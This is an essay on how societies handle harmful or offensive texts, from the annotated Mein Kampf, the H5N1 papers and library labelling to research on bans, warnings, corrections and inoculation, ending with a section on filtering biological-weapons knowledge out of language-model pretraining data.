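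The institute later put the edition online for free, to compete with copies from what Wirsching called "very dubious sources". The editors had hesitated for years. The notes are hard to ignore on paper, but someone copying text from a screen can leave them out. Plöckinger said in 2019 that the online version should make it nearly impossible to extract Hitler's text without the annotations.

### The bird flu papers

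H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In autumn 2011, *Science* was reviewing a paper about it from Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam, and *Nature* was reviewing one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the manuscripts before publication.

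The board advised against publishing either paper in full because, as NIH (2012) summarised it, the methods and other details could allow people who wanted to do harm to repeat the experiments. In a comment that Asia Research News describes in *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*, the board's members acknowledged that the work had "clear benefits" in warning the world about H5N1. They thought that releasing the basic results without the methods would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the risk.

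Many scientists doubted that the two could be separated so neatly. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, said that full details of flu research were essential for public health. Fouchier's team also disagreed with the board but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, quoted in Zimmer (2011), argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. This is a good argument against a compromise in which only approved researchers would see the methods, because a committee can't list people who haven't yet taken an interest in the problem.

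The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to review revised manuscripts. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also supported publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision, but only by 12 votes to 6. The six who still voted no had seen the same material as the majority. NIH said the board had considered clearer information in the manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease and security information. The decisive point was the practical value of the results, especially for monitoring the virus. The text and the evidence had both changed since December, so it is impossible to say how much each affected the decision.

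*The Scientist* reported that the NIH director and the US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. The board went on to draft guidance about which H5N1 research might still call for restricted communication.

### Six books by Dr. Seuss

On 2 March 2021, Dr. Seuss Enterprises, which manages the late children's author's work, announced that it had stopped publishing six of his picture books, including *And to Think That I Saw It on Mulberry Street* and *If I Ran the Zoo*. Critics had objected to their racist imagery for years, but no government or court was involved in the decision. The company said that the books "portray people in ways that are hurtful and wrong" and that it had reviewed its catalogue with a panel that included educators. CBS News' *6 Dr. Seuss books will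 stop being published* (2021) reports that the company had made the decision the year before, after months of discussion.

The announcement sent people looking for the books, including many who had probably not thought about *McElligot's Pool* for decades. Other Dr. Seuss titles filled the top of Amazon's bestseller list, and sellers asked hundreds of dollars for used copies of the withdrawn ones. His sales usually rise around his birthday, but that doesn't explain the prices.

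PEN America's *Booklash*, a 2023 report by the writers' organisation, criticises withdrawals like this one. It examined 16 cases between 2021 and 2023 in which an author, publisher or estate pulled one or more books, none of them over false information, plagiarism or the glorification of violence. Fewer than half of the books were still available to buy, and only four were in print. PEN America accepts that publishers may legally drop any book they like, but it worries that each case makes withdrawal look like a normal response to criticism, which people who want to ban other books can then exploit. It also notes that the estate gave no sign of having considered changing a few words or pictures instead. For older books, it favours adding context over erasure.

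Context is harder to supply for a picture book than for *Mein Kampf*. A four-year-old can absorb a caricature without being able to read the note beside it. A parent reading aloud can explain the picture, but only if they notice the problem. So the estate had a reason to doubt commentary even though the harm was a prejudice. It is less clear that this justified withdrawing all six titles, since much of their content was harmless. The estate could have published altered versions and left the originals to scholars, but it would then have faced the objections Puffin faced when it altered Dahl's books.

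### Annotating a procedure

Suppose an editor gave a set of weapons instructions the Munich treatment. Notes on who wrote them and how many people they killed would leave every step as usable as before. If the editor found an error and corrected it, the instructions would work better. Correcting a lie in *Mein Kampf* has the opposite effect, at least when the correction is well written, because the lie needs the reader to believe it. This is why it makes sense for Germany to tolerate an annotated copy and prosecute a plain one. Nobody would propose the same rule for the weapons instructions. (A similar line separates knowledge from propensity in language models.)

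Where notes are useless, someone still has to weigh publishing a text without them against withholding it. Both bird flu papers came out with working methods and no protective commentary, because most of the board came to think the methods would help public health more than they would help an attacker.

Availability might also explain why the two cases ended differently. *Mein Kampf* was already easy to find before 2016, so refusing to reprint it could achieve little, whereas few people had seen the flu manuscripts. Availability made the case for the 2016 edition much easier, but it was not the only reason for annotating Hitler. He left his so-called second book unpublished, and when the historian Gerhard Weinberg found the manuscript in the United States in 1958, keeping it out of print would have been fairly easy. The Munich institute still published an annotated edition in 1961, with Bavaria's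 consent. According to Wirsching, the institute's guiding idea was to prevent misuse through a scholarly edition.

*Mein Kampf* falls on both sides of the distinction. Besides its arguments, it has chapters on propaganda and organisation in which Hitler explains how to win over a crowd. A note can show that he lied about Vienna, but it can't stop his advice on crowds from working, and a good note on his methods might teach them to someone who had missed the point. The editors printed those chapters in full. They were probably right to, because readers who want to recognise such methods need the explanation too, which is the reason the flu board gave for publishing.

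## Should libraries and archives label or reword offensive material?

The Munich historians spent years writing notes for one book. A public library has far too many books for that, and a national archive may hold millions of files. Their staff have quicker options, though librarians disagree about all of them. They can put a sticker on a spine, add a sentence to a catalogue entry, change the heading under which readers find a book, or keep the book behind a desk.

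### The library association's rule on labels

The American Library Association (ALA) policy *Labeling and Rating Systems*, adopted in its present form in May 2025, distinguishes neutral aids from prejudicial labels. A coloured dot on reference books or a "western" sticker on a novel helps readers find books, and they are free to ignore it. A prejudicial label expresses a judgement about a book's content, language, themes or author in order to warn readers off. The ALA calls such labelling a form of censorship, even when it is well meant. A library can also violate the policy by moving some books to a restricted area or making readers ask staff for them.

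The American Library Association opposes warning labels mainly because it believes people have a right to form their own opinions of what they read. In its view, a library that warns readers off a book assumes that it knows what suits them and that they need its guidance. Its *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, last updated in 2019, adds that people in any community differ over what is offensive, so no one person should judge for the rest. The association considers a cross on the spines of Christian novels to favour one religion, though an "inspirational fiction" sticker can be acceptable. It objects even to the words "contains mild violence" in the catalogue entry for a graphic novel.

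That ruling on violence is hard to accept, because "contains mild violence" is about as factual as "western" and just as easy to ignore. Perhaps the ALA could reply that choosing what to mention is already a judgement, since a catalogue that flags violence but not cruelty to servants implies that only the violence should bother readers.

Aycock (2020), in *Who Censors the Censor?*, objects from inside the profession. Aycock, who directs North Carolina's legislative library, thinks warnings and ratings are poor ways to present a work but better than censoring it. A reader can treat them like the nutritional information on a food packet and still decide what to eat. Disney had recently added warnings about "outdated cultural depictions" to some old films on its streaming service, while one television host wanted it to cut the scenes. If the real alternative is cutting, Aycock is surely right.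 But most library books face no such threat, and for them a warning may only discourage readers. (Experiments described later test how much warnings change what readers take in.)

The ALA treats a label that comes with an item differently. Removing the age rating that a distributor printed on a DVD case could itself be censorship, but the library must not endorse or enforce the rating.

### Whose words are in the catalogue?

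Archivists similarly distinguish the words in a record from the words their own staff wrote about it. Reparative description means revising harmful language in a catalogue while leaving the records unchanged. Unlike Puffin's edits to Roald Dahl's books, these revisions mostly change the institution's own words.

The UK's National Archives holds a file, MH 148/190, from a set on the possible effects of adding fluoride to the water supply. Its catalogue entry contained the word "Mongolism", an offensive old term for Down's syndrome. The National Archives' *Addressing offensive terminology in our catalogue* (2026) describes how staff have been revising such entries. They first have to find out where a word came from. This one is on the file cover, so it came from the file's creators, not a cataloguer. Under The National Archives' *Our approach to offensive terminology*, a creator's wording can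 stay as evidence of its time, but cataloguers should put offensive terms in quotation marks to show that the archive is quoting.

The staff then added the current term and an advisory note to the entry. Readers can now find the file by searching for "Down's syndrome" as well as the old word. Keeping the old word searchable matters to historians, who often have to search in the language of the period.

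Archives can also reword descriptions written by their own cataloguers. The entry for SP 9/201/12, an early 17th-century manuscript, used to include "papist", a hostile word for a Catholic. The manuscript is in French and doesn't contain the word, so The National Archives changed it to "Catholic". The change removes no evidence about the 17th century, but it does remove evidence of how archivists once wrote about Catholics, unless someone keeps the old entry. Under Harvard's *Reparative description workflow*, staff save a PDF of a finding aid, the guide to an archival collection, before revising it. They add a red-bordered box at the top of the PDF to mark it as outdated.

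Some catalogue entries take more thought to reword. One described Lavinia Edwards, a 19th-century Irish actress, as a "hermaphrodite", but the file on her doesn't support this. According to the file, she presented herself as a woman, and many people today would probably call her transgender. The archive didn't know how she saw herself, so it used neither term and quoted what her contemporaries wrote about her.

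A search for offensive words could not settle such cases. One Colonial Office file is about people in the 1940s who objected to a racial slur, and an accurate description of the file has to include the slur. The work is therefore slow. Readers' suggestions lead to about 5,000 corrections of all kinds each year, in a catalogue with more than 37 million descriptions.

Other institutions have different policies. The University of Reading's *Statement on potentially harmful content* promises to add context but says the university does not plan to remove or replace any offensive content in its database. Columbia University Libraries' *Inclusive Editing of Harmful Language in Library and Archival Descriptions* describes software that displays more respectful terms in place of some of the old ones. Reading's policy is less likely to lose evidence, but taken literally it would protect a cataloguer's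 own wording, such as "papist", as carefully as the words in the manuscript itself. The National Archives' approach seems better, provided that someone saves the old entries.

Reparative description can also mean writing an entry where none existed. *What Is Lost in "Restoring Truth and Sanity"* (Allgood and Wagner, 2025) draws on interviews with 29 American archivists about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender collections. One archivist said her institution's only such collection had sat in a box labelled "gay" with no finding aid. Researchers had no way to learn that it was there, even though nobody had censored it.

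### The "Illegal aliens" heading

Subject headings are standard terms that group books on the same topic. Thousands of libraries rely on the Library of Congress's list. The American Library Association (ALA) considers headings neutral aids, though it concedes that many reflect outdated views. In 1971, the librarian Sanford Berman published a book about the prejudices in them. LLRX's *Classification as Colonization* (2025) goes further and calls the Library of Congress's long use of the heading "Illegal aliens" an exercise of power rather than objectivity.

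Students at Dartmouth College found the subject heading "Illegal aliens" while doing research and began campaigning against it in 2014. Librarians in the ALA later supported them. In March 2016 the Library of Congress agreed to drop the heading, having concluded that the phrase had become pejorative. It planned to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) put the number of catalogue records to revise at about 6,900.

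A few months later the House of Representatives ordered the library to keep the old heading to match the wording of federal law. According to Library Learning Space (2019), Congress had never intervened over a change of heading before. Its reason had some merit, since people who look up a legal status may well search for the term in the statute. But the catalogue also covers books about other countries, where American statutes don't apply. A catalogue can also direct searches for an old heading to the new one, so readers would have lost little from the change.

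The library finally announced a replacement on 12 November 2021. GPO's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”* explains that cataloguers now use two headings together, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", so "illegal" describes the immigration and no longer the person. *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)* quotes a letter in which Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the decision an "Orwellian attempt to manipulate and control language", and reports that some librarians still found the new terms dehumanizing.

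Control of the list has become less settled. President Trump's administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. The library's leadership remained in question in January 2026, according to American Libraries' *One Year of the Trump Administration* (2026). Trump had declared one man acting librarian, while the library's website listed another.

### Federal warnings and federal edits since 2025

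Many institutions also publish a general statement that their collections contain offensive material. In *Moving Beyond “…of its time”*, Kohn and McKinnon collect such statements from research libraries in the United States and Canada and note that no specific guidelines exist for writing them. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) put a warning banner at the top of every page of its online catalogue after an internal task force recommended one. NARA explained that the banner was not connected to any specific record.

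A warning on every page doesn't single out any page, which partly avoids the ALA's objection. But it gives readers no information about the page they are viewing. One such warning also appeared above the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution, as a critic complained in the Federalist Society's *Harmful Language in the U.S. Constitution* (2021).

It is unclear what has happened to the banner since Trump returned to office in January 2025. NARA still had posts about its principles for reparative description online in July 2026. Unbreaking's *Archives & History*, a timeline of changes to federal historical material, has no entry about the banner between late March 2025 and March 2026, though it has many about exhibits, websites and books.

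In March 2025 Trump signed an order called "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History", on the grounds that ideology had distorted accounts of the country's past. That August the White House told the Smithsonian's museums to begin replacing "divisive or ideologically driven language", according to *August 13, 2025 Advocacy Update* (2025) from ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies. Lonnie Bunch, the Smithsonian's head, replied that the Smithsonian would conduct its own review. The National Park Service took down exhibits on slavery at the President's House in Philadelphia in January 2026, then put panels back after a judge intervened. In June it published a list of more than 60 changes. E&E News' *From Medgar Evers to Acadia, national parks rewrite the story* reports that they included the removal of a tribal land acknowledgment, which resembles a harmful-language statement. The same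 month a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the government to reinstall displays it had removed from parks, as Cushing (2026) reports in *Judge Says Trump’s Attempt To Rewrite History At National Parks Is Illegal*.

Some of the administration's methods resemble those of reparative description. In December 2024 the Government Publishing Office was inviting readers to report harmful language in its catalogue. Five months later the Interior Department ordered signs asking park visitors to report "negative" information about Americans. The administration could also point out that a park panel, like a catalogue entry, is the institution's own writing and not a historical record.

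That is true, so the difference must be whether the new text is more accurate and whether anyone can find the old one. "Catholic" describes the French manuscript better than "papist" did. By contrast, the Defense Department restored a web page about Ira Hayes, a Native American veteran who helped raise the flag on Iwo Jima, without the references to his ethnicity. Nothing in the old page was wrong, and readers of the new one learn less. The American Historical Association objected in March 2025 that agencies had altered historians' articles without telling the authors or acknowledging the revision. The Park Service's list at least provides a record of the changes, though it came after them.

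### The poison cabinet

A library can also keep a text intact but limit who reads it. A reader has to ask for the book and may have to give a scholarly reason. Germans call such a restricted collection a *Giftschrank*, or "poison cabinet", after the locked cupboard where a pharmacist keeps dangerous substances. Thomas Bowdler similarly advised families to move *Othello* to the cabinet.

Unlike removal and rewriting, restriction preserves the evidence, and it spares people who would otherwise come across the material by accident. New York City's records department, DORIS, takes a mild version of this approach. Its *Harmful Content Remediation Project Update* says that researchers and the public can still use the inventory to request content that the department judges harmful. But readers must know that the material exists and be willing to ask a stranger for it, and a teenager with an embarrassing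 question probably won't ask. The ALA therefore has good reason to count restricted shelves as a kind of prejudicial label.

The other difficulty with restricting access is who decides what to restrict. In May 2025 the Defense Department told schools on military bases to "sequester" library books that promoted "divisive concepts and gender ideology". A court later released a list of 596 titles, and in October a judge ordered the department to return books to school libraries on bases in Virginia, Kentucky, Italy and Japan. Keeping rare Nazi pamphlets in a locked cabinet does little damage if anyone can ask to see them, but when officials can lock away current books in a school whose pupils have no other library nearby, the restriction is hard to tell from a ban.

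### A contested book in Halifax

In 2021, Halifax Public Libraries in Nova Scotia, Canada, faced demands to remove the two copies it had bought of Abigail Shrier's *Irreversible Damage*, which attributes a rise in transgender identification among teenage girls to social contagion. An open letter asked the library not to include the book in its collection, and Mila McKay, a trans and non-binary student, started a petition to remove it. After meeting the critics, the library kept the book and told them that suppressing access would be censorship.

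It did make two changes to the online catalogue, according to the Halifax Examiner. It added a link to resources for parents of trans children, and it replaced the publisher's description of the book with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The excerpt noted that no major professional institution recognised "rapid onset gender dysphoria", the concept that the book endorses.

Under the ALA's rule, which doesn't bind a Canadian library, these additions would be borderline. The ALA lets catalogues include reviews and other evaluations if they are chosen by neutral criteria, but Halifax added its link because of a complaint about one book. However, a publisher's description is written to sell the book and is no more neutral than a critical summary. Replacing the description gave readers a relevant fact and didn't stop anyone from borrowing the book.

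The additions did not satisfy the critics. Halifax Pride ended its partnership with the library, and several writers cancelled readings. One of them, Tom Ryan, pointed out that the library already declined to buy books advocating gay conversion therapy. This is a fair reply to the charge of censorship, because a library that chooses its stock leaves out most books without announcing it. Ajay Parasram, a historian at Dalhousie University, argued that a public library, unlike an archive, has no duty to carry everything published. Adam Reid of Halifax Pride made a similar point when he accepted *Mein Kampf*'s place in the library as a historical document.

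But a book can't become a historical document if no library buys it when it is new. The catalogue notes were a reasonable compromise, although someone who takes *Irreversible Damage* straight from the shelf sees neither the link nor the new description.

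## Do bans, warnings and corrections change what readers take in?

Arguments about labels and bans rest on guesses about how readers will react. The American Library Association assumes that a warning discourages people from reading a book, while people who write warnings hope to prepare readers for what is inside. Economists and psychologists have tested several of these guesses. They found that content warnings do very little and most bans go unnoticed, but that explaining why a claim is wrong has clearer benefits.

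Many of the results below are in standard deviations:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of two groups and s is the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### Book bans and demand

*Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a note from October 1877, reports that an attempt to suppress a book in England raised its sales from 500 copies to about 125,000. The book was almost certainly Charles Knowlton's birth-control manual *Fruits of Philosophy*, whose publishers had stood trial that June. People now call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, who made a photograph of her house famous by trying to limit who saw it. Such stories are a poor guide to what usually happens, because people don't tell them about books that were successfully suppressed.

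*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used lending data from 38 US states between January 2021 and June 2022 to study the 25 titles that school districts and public libraries banned most often. In the six months after each title's first ban, loans of the banned titles rose by about 12% relative to loans of 349 other books that had been about as popular but dealt with other subjects. The rise was almost as large in states that had no bans.

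But the other 443 of the 468 banned books in the data set showed no detectable change. Even among the top 25, the gains went to books that had less experienced authors or drew a lot of attention on Twitter. A ban seems to attract readers only when people hear about it and don't already know the author.

Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024), in *Book bans in political context*, examined all 2,532 bans that PEN America recorded for the 2021–22 school year and found that state and national interest in the books hardly changed. This is partly because there was little interest to measure in the first place. Most of the books were obscure, and many were children's stories with diverse characters. In *Quantifying the origins and impacts of book bans in U.S. public schools* (Spoon, Langrock and colleagues, 2023), the same team reported that it had sales data for only 13% of the bans and Google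 search data for 62%.

Neither result shows what happened to readers in the places with bans. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had totals for each state, not for each library, and a statewide rise doesn't help a pupil whose school has removed the book. They did find that after bans elsewhere, children in Seattle, where the library still had the books, borrowed the banned titles about 19% more than comparable books. The increase came mainly from children who had not recently borrowed anything about race or gender identity.

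Bans may also affect books that nobody has challenged. For a study summarised in Brookings' *Politics and school libraries*, Mumma searched high-school catalogues in October 2022 for 65 recent LGBTQ+ titles. Schools in districts with book challenges were 55% less likely to have a given title, after allowing for how many older ones they owned. However, the average chance of finding any one of these titles was only about 1 in 100, and the sample included just 82 schools in challenged districts. Mumma calls the evidence suggestive. If it holds up, this effect on buying could matter more than the publicity that bans attract, because pupils won't see news coverage of a book their librarian decided not to order.

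### Trigger warnings

A trigger warning tells people that upcoming material may remind them of bad experiences. Research on whether it helps is new. While preparing *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect* (2019), Sanson, Strange and Garry found no direct tests until another team published one experiment in 2018. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). In most of them, researchers warned a random half of the participants, showed everyone something distressing and measured their reactions straight away.

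The table's effect sizes come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a summary of the 2022 preprint. The study counts come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, an article on the published version.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (d) | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
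| Distress after it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding it | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

People who saw a warning were more anxious before seeing the material than people who didn't, and just as upset afterwards. Both groups understood the material about equally well, though only three studies tested this. Some studies of avoidance found that warnings had no effect, while others found that under certain conditions a warning made people more likely to look.

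This counts against the library association's fear that warnings drive readers away. But volunteers in an experiment may be less likely to walk out than someone browsing a shelf is to pick another book, so the evidence isn't decisive. The participants were also mostly Western adults in single sessions, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*. The same article describes a use for warnings that these outcomes don't measure. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities prohibit seeing images or hearing names of people who have died, and a warning lets viewers observe the prohibition, regardless of its effect on their anxiety.

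Bridgland and two colleagues later studied warnings outside the laboratory by asking 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a week-long diary of the warnings they saw on social media. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were no more likely to avoid it. Bridgland describes a "forbidden fruit" effect, but the study can't establish one because it had no comparison group that saw the same posts without warnings.

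Warnings don't appear to affect what students think of a teacher either. In *Sending Signals*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 738 American undergraduates a short lecture on trauma. Adding a trigger warning at the start made no overall difference to how the students rated the instructor.

Students like warnings all the same. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (2024), Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis report that 83% of their German sample wanted them before upsetting material and 44% thought warnings improved their own understanding. Bridgland still gives warnings in class, but tells students that a warning won't change how they react. That seems a sensible compromise, because it offers the warning as a courtesy without promising protection.

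### The warehouse fire

Corrections aim instead to change what the reader believes. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) describes the classic experiment, which builds on an earlier design by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report says that someone had stored cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrects this, saying the closet was empty. Some participants never see the correction, and others never read about the paint.

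The researchers then asked questions that the reports did not answer directly, such as why there was so much smoke or what caused the explosions. Many people who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas, though they could usually repeat the correction when asked. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a claim they know has been retracted.

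In one version of the experiment, the reports also mentioned evidence of arson, and readers relied on the paint much less. This suggests that when a correction offers no other explanation for the smoke, readers prefer the discredited one to none. An editor who merely writes "this is false" beside a slander has the same problem, because the reader may still wonder why everyone believed it.

In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small average effect after a correction (r = −0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1 in size). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well when they were delayed, when the false claim had come from a credible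 source, or when people had heard it many times.

Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell*, an earlier synthesis, compared types of correction. Rebuttals worked better than warnings given in advance, and appeals to coherence worked better than plain fact-checking. These averages call for some caution, because real misinformation was harder to correct than claims researchers had made up, and political misinformation was harder to correct than health misinformation. The warehouse case is about as easy to correct as possible, since readers have no stake in where the paint was.

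A more pessimistic meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science fail on average, and *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends that conclusion. Butler and colleagues objected that the result came from pooling two different effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains the problem with an imaginary study in which people read fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID. Suppose a correction lowers their belief by 20 points, but leaves it 20 points higher than if they had never read the claim. The drop counts as +20 for correction, and the remaining belief counts as −20 for persistence. Their average is zero, although the correction removed half the damage. The critics have the better argument, because the two numbers measure different things and only the first shows whether corrections help.

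Corrections also have to repeat the claim they correct, and repetition alone can make a statement feel truer. Some people therefore worry that debunking backfires, as the historian Moshe Zimmermann did about the Munich notes on *Mein Kampf*. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections with 10,100 participants on 52 political issues where a correction might plausibly have strengthened the false belief, and didn't find that effect on any of them. Their corrections were short and direct, however, so the result is less reassuring about a long note that reaches the main fact only in its last sentence.

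A correction can't help readers who never see it. Chan and Albarracín (2017), in *Countering False Beliefs*, observe that science often fails to get corrections to readers, because readers don't reliably learn from retractions that a published finding is invalid.

### Teaching the mistake with the fact

A teacher can leave a common mistake out of the lesson or put it in and explain it. Refutation texts do the latter. They state a misconception, say that it is wrong and explain why. One on the seasons might read:

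> Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. This is wrong. The Earth is nearest in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. Summer comes to whichever half of the planet is tilted towards the Sun.

An ordinary textbook would print only the last sentence. Comparing the two is close to a direct test of removal against explanatory rewriting, at least for false claims.

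People learn more from a refutation text, which states a misconception and corrects it, than from a text that gives only the correct explanation. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations. This means the average reader of a refutation text would outscore about 66% of those who read the other kind. The usual explanation is that people have to think about the wrong idea and the right one together to notice that they conflict. A student who reads only that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons can accept all of it and still believe that distance from the Sun matters too.

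In *A Critical Review of the Refutation Text Literature*, Zengilowski and colleagues (2021) warn of confounds in this research. One is length, because a refutation adds sentences and the extra reading might help by itself. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) controlled for length in *Saying the Wrong Thing*. They randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four videos on Newton's laws: a concise lecture, the same lecture padded with interesting extra information, the lecture with common misconceptions added and refuted, or a conversation between a student and a tutor that covered those misconceptions. The two videos with misconceptions produced the largest gains, about 0.8 standard deviations more than the concise lecture. Students who knew little physics gained most, and those who knew more were no worse off.

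Some evidence suggests that the benefit of refutation lasts. In *The Effect of Refuting Misconceptions in the Introductory Psychology Class*, Kowalski and Taylor (2009) compared students' beliefs at the start and end of a course, and refutation changed more of those beliefs than ordinary teaching did. But few students feel insulted to learn that they were wrong about Newtonian physics. People may be more resistant when a refutation targets a prejudice, and these studies provide little evidence on that.

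### Inoculation

Inoculation means refuting a misleading argument before people encounter it in full. They first see a weakened version along with the reasons it fails, in the hope that they will recognise and resist the full version later. The name comes from vaccination, though the analogy is only approximate.

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested inoculation on beliefs that few people question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for the belief, while others read arguments against it along with refutations. When both groups faced a stronger attack in a later session, the second group held on to the belief better. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined 54 such tests and found an average advantage of 0.43 standard deviations over no treatment. Inoculation also worked better than purely supportive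 messages. It protected people about as well against arguments the refutations had not mentioned as against those they had, which is useful because nobody can foresee every argument.

Recent work targets manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, rather than particular claims. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made videos of about a minute and a half and ran two of them as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers to identify the technique in a sample headline. Across about 22,600 people, those who had seen an advertisement answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. The gain was modest, though the advertisements were cheap. Because the study measured only the answer to a single question, it doesn't show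 that anyone believed fewer false stories afterwards.

The benefit of inoculation also fades. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Protection from a text or video could last about a month, while protection from a game seemed to wear off sooner. Reminders extended the protection, which suggests that people lose it mainly because they forget the lesson.

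The most serious criticism of inoculation is that it may just make people suspicious. If players of an inoculation game come to rate both true and false headlines as less reliable, they have become more distrustful without getting better at telling the two apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of two such games and concluded that the games had this effect. Simchon and colleagues (2025) then applied a similar method to 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more distrustful overall. Some of these researchers helped to develop the interventions, so an independent synthesis would be useful, but their analysis draws on more evidence. The criticism probably applies to some games but not to inoculation in general.

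### Labels and explanations

Warning labels can reduce belief in false posts even without giving reasons. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers*, combined 21 online experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels on false news posts reduced belief in them by about 28% on average, and by about 13% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. Readers learn from these labels that fact-checkers judged a particular post to be false. A warning such as "This may be distressing" gives no information about whether the material is accurate, so it is unsurprising that comprehension stays the same.

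In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) compared two warnings. They told some participants that the media don't always check facts, and gave others a specific account of how people go on relying on retracted claims. The specific warning reduced this reliance more, and it worked best when combined with an alternative explanation of the events.

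Detail may matter in trigger warnings too. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which Willems and colleagues showed 143 adults a violent 12-minute film. Over the next three days, people who had read only that the film might be distressing had more unwanted memories of it than people who had read a description of its contents. Those who saw only an age restriction had no such increase. Overall distress was similar in all three groups. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the result needs repeating.

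The strongest case for explanation comes from education. Kowalski and Taylor worked with a real course, and Muller and colleagues worked with physics students learning physics, although through online videos. Most of the evidence on corrections, fact-check labels and trigger warnings comes from short sessions, many of them online, in which participants read what the researchers gave them and answered questions soon after. The YouTube test reached people in an ordinary setting, but they were asked almost nothing. The library records cover real borrowing but don't show what anyone learned.

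Readers can skip explanatory notes, so the editors of an annotated edition of *Mein Kampf* printed theirs around the text. A language model processes all the text it is trained on, including any notes, but we can't tell from this alone what it learns from a claim marked false.

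## What does a language model fail to learn when documents are removed?

A language model starts training with no beliefs, unlike physics students, who bring misconceptions to the lecture that researchers can't remove beforehand. Researchers can therefore train one model on all the documents and another without some of them, then test what the second model didn't learn. Removing documents works best for technical knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

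### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues aimed to train an otherwise normal model with little knowledge of biological weapons. For safety, they used a harmless substitute for that knowledge, the scientific background covered by WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio is a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

Their filter begins with a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects, and the team kept those reasonably specific to such papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and the less useful "bioinformatics". A program searches every document for these terms, which takes very little computation. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set.

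A classifier then examines the flagged documents. The team made it by fine-tuning a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples. The examples labelled by experts were almost all scientific papers, so another model rewrote many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge outside journals. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above about 1%. The team chose this low threshold because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping harmful ones. Building and running the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

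A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes every flagged document. In pretraining it removed 8.42% of documents.

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion contained more science and examples of instructions. In this final stage, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The models given filtered data were trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

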